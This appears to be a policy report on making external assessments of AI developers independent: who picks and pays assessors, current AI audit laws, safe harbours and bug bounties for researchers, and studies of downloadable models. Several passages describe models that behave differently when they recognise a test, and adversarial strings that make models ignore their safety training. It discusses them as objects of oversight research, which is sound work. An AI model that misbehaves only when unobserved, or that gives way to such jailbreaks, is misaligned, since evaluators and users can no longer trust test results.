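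Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so it is unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

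Because the experimenters made these changes together, nobody can tell from the main results how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect.

### What transfers to AI, and what doesn't

The incentive carries over well to AI assessments. Suppose an assessment of developer A is worth $2 million to an evaluation organisation. If developer A chooses its assessor, the organisation might have an 80% chance of being rehired after a mild report and a 20% chance after a harsh one, so a harsh report reduces its expected income by $1.2 million. If a fund instead draws next year's assessor at random from four eligible organisations, the chance is 25% after either report, and a harsh one doesn't reduce expected income.

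This problem extends beyond small auditors in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for a package of securities could get it from another rating agency.

The back-checks are harder to copy. A second team can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit. Some AI tests can be repeated too, provided the developer keeps the exact version of the model that the first team tested. But no instrument can confirm a judgement such as that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, so a second team could only review the same evidence and see whether it agreed.

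Having few assessments also makes back-checks less likely to catch falsification. If a fifth of all reports are back-checked, an auditor who falsifies five reports has a 67% chance of being caught at least once, while an evaluator that falsifies its only report of the year has a 20% chance. With just three developers to cover, however, a fund could afford to recheck part of every report.

There may also be too few evaluators to draw from. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff and the people developers already hire. Suppose six organisations can do the work, but three have business or ownership ties to developer A. A draw among the other three still prevents developer A from picking its favourite. If only one organisation can examine a model's internals, a draw is impossible, and the money would be better spent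 on training a competing evaluator.

Random assignment also doesn't prevent job offers or stop a developer from giving its evaluator poor access. Gujarat's plants were legally required to undergo audits, but a developer with no such requirement could turn the assigned evaluator away.

### A fund that assigns and pays assessors

Kalkar and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for AI in their design for independent verification organisations. A law would require companies to pay fees into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex assessments. The fund's administrator would choose, assign and pay the assessors, and neither companies nor assessors would help govern the fund. A separate body would decide which organisations qualify.

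Qualified organisations would bid by submitting plans for the assessment. The administrator would check their competence and security before comparing prices, so that the cheapest bid didn't win automatically. If several bidders were good enough, it could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. It would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating tests, the proposal's closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks. Neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto its use.

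The design copies the experiment's payment and selection rules and adds a neutral authority whose decisions on access disputes would bind both sides. Its main weakness is that most of the institutions it needs don't exist yet. A voluntary version would be easier to start, but a company that disliked an assignment could stop paying.

The example broker could run a small version of this arrangement. If the three developers together paid $6 million a year and one assessment of each cost $1.5 million, the broker would have $1.5 million left for repeat tests and administration. It would need to separate this work from its requests for researchers' access, because developer A could otherwise offer better access in return for a more lenient assessor.

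### What current AI law secures

Most current provisions leave the choice of assessor to the developer, and few create a clear duty to grant access.

| Provision | What it creates | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A promise by the companies that sign | The developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | A power for the Commission to demand access to a model | The Commission |
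| Illinois SB 315 | A duty to undergo yearly audits from 2028 | Apparently the developer |
| California SB 813 | An official label for assessors | Whoever hires them |
| White House accord | A promise to hire an outside auditor | The developer |

The EU code's safety chapter goes into the most detail about external evaluators. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified, independent outsiders test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early on and couldn't appoint one. The second exception could apply often because the field is so small. A company that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also promise to give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version of the model with the fewest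 safeguards. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

Article 92 of the AI Act is more powerful. If the Commission lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. This takes the choice of assessor and the decision on access away from the developer. But the power is for the Commission's own investigations, so outside researchers can't use it to pursue their own questions.

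Illinois creates a real duty, but only for large frontier developers and catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the laws, the Illinois law names no authority to approve them. If developers hire and pay their own auditors, much will depend on the interpretation of "financially independent". An auditor that gets a third of its income from one developer has a lot to lose by displeasing that developer, even if it owns no shares in the company.

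California's SB 813 lets a state agency designate verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Official status may help a buyer avoid an incompetent assessor, but developers don't have to hire an assessor or give one access. Connecticut's pilot gives companies more reason to take part. The state can approve up to five organisations, and a company that passes an assessment by one of them can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That benefit could also encourage companies to look for the most lenient organisation.

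Two federal proposals would go further by requiring twice-yearly assessments by government-licensed organisations. One of them, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect these organisations from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. This would stop a developer from threatening an assessor with a ruinous lawsuit, but it would also protect assessors who do careless work.

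The White House accord is entirely voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed it in September 2026. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December.

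Auditors themselves have complained about the lack of rules. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. A firm could therefore help design a developer's safety controls and then judge them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

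### Rotation and lost expertise

Replacing an assessor every few years limits how close it can get to a developer, but each new assessor has to learn how the developer's systems work. Suppose a yearly assessment lasts 20 weeks, and a new team spends six of them learning while a returning team spends two. Changing the team every year leaves 70% of the time for assessment. Changing it every three years leaves 83%, and every five years 86%. Most of the benefit of experience therefore comes by the third year, and the case for keeping the same team is weaker after that.

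These figures are guesses, and the learning period could be much longer for work on a model's internals. A fund could reduce the loss by replacing half the team at a time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets a similar compromise for American financial auditing. The partner who leads a company's audit must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay, along with its records and most of its staff. A similar rule for AI evaluators would deal with personal friendships but not with the organisation's dependence on the client.

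Rotating assessors can make things worse if the developer picks each replacement, because the developer then has a regular opportunity to drop a strict assessor without explaining why. An independent body should take over choosing assessors before anyone sets term limits.

### Legal compulsion and voluntary cooperation

Developers have so far voluntarily given their deepest access to outsiders such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR. In the US, several developers agreed in May 2026 to give a government centre early access to their models, according to EY. Article 40 is legally binding, but it hadn't led to any approved requests for non-public data in over ten months.

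A company under a legal order may supply only what the order names, and its engineers may stop speaking freely once lawyers have to approve every answer. These are good reasons to doubt that a law alone could give evaluators the access they need inside a developer.

But voluntary access stays deep only as long as the developer wants it to, and Apollo Research had no authority it could appeal to in its dispute with OpenAI. The comparison is also a little unfair to Article 40, because its procedure is new and opens confidential data to qualified researchers anywhere, whereas developers have admitted only a handful of organisations they chose.

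A law could set a minimum and leave developers free to offer more. It would require access to certain models and records, let an outside body choose the assessor, and set deadlines short enough to keep up with model releases. The UK's financial regulator has a similar power to order an independent review of a firm at the firm's expense, and can either appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm do so.

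Kalkar and colleagues suggest a rule that would give developers a reason to disclose more than the minimum. An assessor could report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. If developer A supplied only the records the law required, and these weren't enough to determine whether its model behaves differently during tests, the assessor would report publicly that nobody outside the company had been able to confirm its claim. Developer A could then show the assessor the activations or explain to its customers why it had not.

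## Deciding what to do with a broker that fails the checks

Averaging a broker's scores on the checks can give a badly wrong answer, because high scores on some checks may not make up for a failure on another. Suppose an outsider marks the example broker out of ten. It gets 9 each for its funding, board, staff rules and published records, but 1 for access, because developer A can cut it off with 30 days' notice for any reason. The average is 7.4, which looks like a comfortable pass. But if developer A stops supplying activations, the broker can't provide them to our researcher, however independent its board is.

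A finding has to get through every stage from application to publication, so success at one stage can't make up for failure at another. Developers supplied access for only six of the 30 conduct studies that the example broker's staff approved, and asked for material cuts to about a sixth of all its reports. If reports on conduct were cut no more often than the rest, about five of the studies led to a complete report. Ending all the cuts would raise that to six, while ending the developers' refusals to supply access would raise it to about 25. A perfect register of staff ties would leave the number at about five, though readers would have more reason to believe those reports.

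### Ranking the faults

The worst faults can stop a finding from being made, because nobody knows what a study would have found if it never took place. Faults that can stop publication are less serious, because the developer may still fix the problem described in a suppressed report, or an official may read it. Faults that only lower trust usually do the least damage, because another team can repeat a published study that people doubt.

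Undisclosed ties to a developer should count more heavily against a broker that declares models safe. People who distrust a warning may run more tests, but if a broker with hidden ties says the developer's model is safe, others may stop looking for problems.

Suppose the outsider finds these faults in the example broker:

| Fault | Worst thing it can do to a finding | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
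| Developer A can end access with 30 days' notice, for any reason | Stop anyone from making it | Developer A |
| Developers can refuse approved studies without giving a reason | Stop anyone from making it | The developers |
| A staff member who owns shares in developer A decides applications | Stop anyone from making it | The broker |
| Developer A must approve every report in writing | Stop publication | Developer A |
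| The board can shelve a report by simple majority, with developers' nominees voting | Stop publication | The broker |
| Developer A can read researchers' queries | Lower trust | Developer A |
| Two outside reviewers didn't disclose past consulting work | Lower trust | The broker |

The right response to a failed check depends on how much harm the broker's rules allow the fault to cause. If the shareholder gave advice but made no decisions, the only harm from his shares would be lower trust in the broker.

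On these results, the example broker is useful for studies that developers don't mind but unreliable for any that could embarrass developer A. This doesn't prove capture, because the developers, not the broker, turned down most of the approved conduct studies. If the broker objected each time and published the figures, it is weak but honest. If it hid the refusals or stopped approving such studies, the case for capture would be much stronger.

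### Four ways to respond

| Response | Evidence that should trigger it | Cost to a researcher | Cost to a funder | Cost to a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, with disclosure | The remaining faults only lower trust, and the broker lets people describe them | Some credibility | Its name makes the broker look better | It has to repeat important tests before acting on them |
| Set conditions and a deadline | A fault can stop a finding, but whoever can fix it is negotiating in writing | Delay, perhaps until a newer model is out | It pays while the fault continues | It has weak evidence in the meantime |
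| Use the broker only for some topics | The serious faults affect one developer or one kind of study | She needs another route for the rest | It pays for two routes | It needs legal powers for the excluded topics |
| Leave | The deadline passes, or the broker hides a fault or misstates a finding | Deep access | Its influence over the broker | Possibly the developers' voluntary cooperation |

A condition should name a document and a date, because a demand to "become more independent" is too vague to check. The broker could move the shareholder to other work within a week and change its voting rules within a few months. It can do both without developer A, so it is responsible if it has done neither by the deadline. Changing the notice period or the approval clause requires developer A's signature, so a funder should ask to see the broker's written request and the reply. The funder should be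 more patient with a broker that asked and was refused than with one that never asked.

A funder can make a broker worse by leaving. Suppose a charity pays $2 million of the example broker's $6 million budget and developers pay the rest. If the charity withdraws, the developers' share rises from two-thirds to 100%. The charity would do better to stay while the broker is still doing some good, provided the charity can publish its criticisms. It should leave once its name mainly helps persuade people that the broker is independent.

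Using the broker only for some topics carries a similar risk. If researchers take their safe studies to the broker and their awkward ones elsewhere, its acceptance rate will rise even though nothing has improved. They should tell the broker which studies they are withholding and why, and the broker should publish how many have been withheld.

A threat to leave is also credible only if the researcher has a decent alternative. Suppose our researcher values her full study at 10 and a simpler test of developer A's public model at 4. If she is 90% sure that she could carry out and publish the simpler test, it is worth 3.6 to her, so she should use the broker only if it gives her more than a 36% chance of publishing the full study. If fear of an account ban halves her confidence in the simpler test, that threshold falls to 18%. Protecting people who test public models could therefore improve the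 terms a broker has to offer, even to researchers who never leave.

### Testing public models under a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise, or a legal rule, that good-faith safety research won't lead to lawsuits or account bans. Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in March 2024, divided it into a legal safe harbour, which prevents the company from suing, and a technical one, which prevents it from suspending the researcher's account or restricting her use of the model. She needs both, since a company that has promised not to sue can still close the account her other projects depend on.

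At that time, Google and Meta gave legal protection only to conventional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. OpenAI had added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its protections after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, which weakens a promise meant to protect their critics.

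Developers now also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes their terms as of early June 2026.

| Developer | What the bounty covers | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biology-related jailbreaks and security flaws, in a private programme | Participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part |
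| OpenAI | Biology-related jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, from April to June | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers and findings |
| Google | Listed kinds of AI abuse and security flaws | The researcher chooses when to publish, but Google expects notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | Meta gets reasonable time to investigate first |
| xAI | Conventional security flaws; excludes model behaviour | The finding stays confidential until xAI closes the report |
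| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral | No public bounty found | |

A bounty is a poor substitute for a safe harbour. The index mentions a safe harbour for only one of these programmes, Meta's, and that safe harbour covers only people who act in good faith and comply fully with the rules. The index records no promise from any of the nine developers to keep a researcher's account open. The two bounties for biology-related jailbreaks also have the strictest secrecy rules, so a researcher could earn $25,000 or more for a finding and be unable to tell anyone about it.

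OpenAI's broader safety bounty, opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Both the bounty and OpenAI's separate policy on technical vulnerabilities exclude jailbreaks. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lets evaluators publish independent tests of its released models without approval. Someone who wants to publish may therefore be better off outside the bounty programmes.

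Some developers have not disclosed their policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) included this disclosure among seven criteria about monitoring models after release. IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. The index gives credit for disclosing a policy, so a good score doesn't mean that the policy is generous.

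Companies that want to offer researchers better protection can copy HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched it in January 2026 as a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts the statement exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis" and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing its technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith. Anthropic and xAI run their bounties through HackerOne, but that doesn't commit them to this statement.

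The statement has gaps that matter to critics of a company. It covers only research that people report to the company while its programme is active, and only if their main purpose is to make the AI system or its users safer. A study of copyright or broken promises might not qualify. The statement also doesn't cover when a researcher may publish, and it includes no explicit promise to leave her account open.

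US law fills few of these gaps. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. But companies can still sue, and much AI safety research isn't security research. The Copyright Office has concluded that the ban on breaking digital locks doesn't apply to common ways of testing AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that this conclusion gives researchers an argument against some legal threats but isn't an exemption, and that other techniques may still be risky.

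Our researcher needs less protection than most, because her paired prompts are ordinary tasks and don't ask the model to break any rules. She could measure how often developer A's public model misbehaves with and without signs of a test. But she couldn't explain the difference or test an unreleased model.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

The Ad Observatory, a New York University (NYU) project that studied political advertising on Facebook, shows what can happen to researchers who go ahead without permission. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why each ad had reached them. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out much of this targeting information.

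In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the researchers shut the project down and delete their data. They refused. In August 2021, without going to court, Facebook disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its ad archive's data interface and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts. The researchers said that this also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project.

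Facebook said that the extension collected information about people without their consent, and that a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. Privacy was a fair concern, since Facebook had recently paid a $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' data, but those people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. An FTC official then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

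The official's letter undermined Facebook's justification but didn't restore the researchers' accounts. A promise not to sue wouldn't have helped either, because Facebook never sued. The researchers needed a technical safe harbour, with privacy rules agreed in advance and someone other than Facebook to decide whether they had followed them.

Longpre and colleagues point out that AI developers have even more control because outsiders can't see the answers other people get. A team that plans to test a model without permission should therefore assume it may lose its accounts. It can collect the data it needs before telling the company about the study, and arrange for a second team elsewhere to repeat the main test. It should also warn colleagues whose work depends on the same accounts. Opening new accounts to get around a ban would probably break the company's terms and make a claim of good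 faith harder to defend.

### Studying downloadable models

Nobody can cut off access to a model that researchers have already downloaded. According to the Future of Life Institute, as of June 2026 DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published the full weights of their frontier models, while OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had done so only for less powerful ones. Our researcher could run Z.ai's GLM-5 on her university's machines, record every activation, retrain the model and keep the same version for years.

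She might find a pattern of activations that appears when GLM-5 recognises a test, and show that the model misbehaves more when she suppresses that pattern. This would show that such a mechanism can exist and give her a method for finding it. It wouldn't show that developer A's model works the same way, because the companies trained their models differently.

Results from downloadable models can carry over very unevenly to closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) computed strings of text that made downloadable models ignore their safety training, then tried the same strings on closed models. The attack usually worked on GPT-3.5 but succeeded only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. Someone who had studied only the downloadable models couldn't have predicted that difference.

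Researchers also can't learn much about the safeguards around a closed model by studying a downloadable one. When a commercial system refuses a request, the refusal may come from a filter on the user's message, from the model itself or from the product's interface. The weights contain only the model, and they don't come with a full account of its training. Wan and colleagues looked for five facts about each company's training data, such as its size and the languages in it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which had published their main model's weights, each disclosed only the size.

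The two alternatives are more useful together. Suppose the researcher's work on GLM-5 suggests that the model recognises tests by the layout of the task. She can then give developer A's public model ordinary tasks in that layout. If its rate of misbehaviour falls from 30% to 6%, she has good evidence that the layout affects its behaviour, even without access to its activations. She would still need developer A's training records to know whether it is training its next model in the same way.
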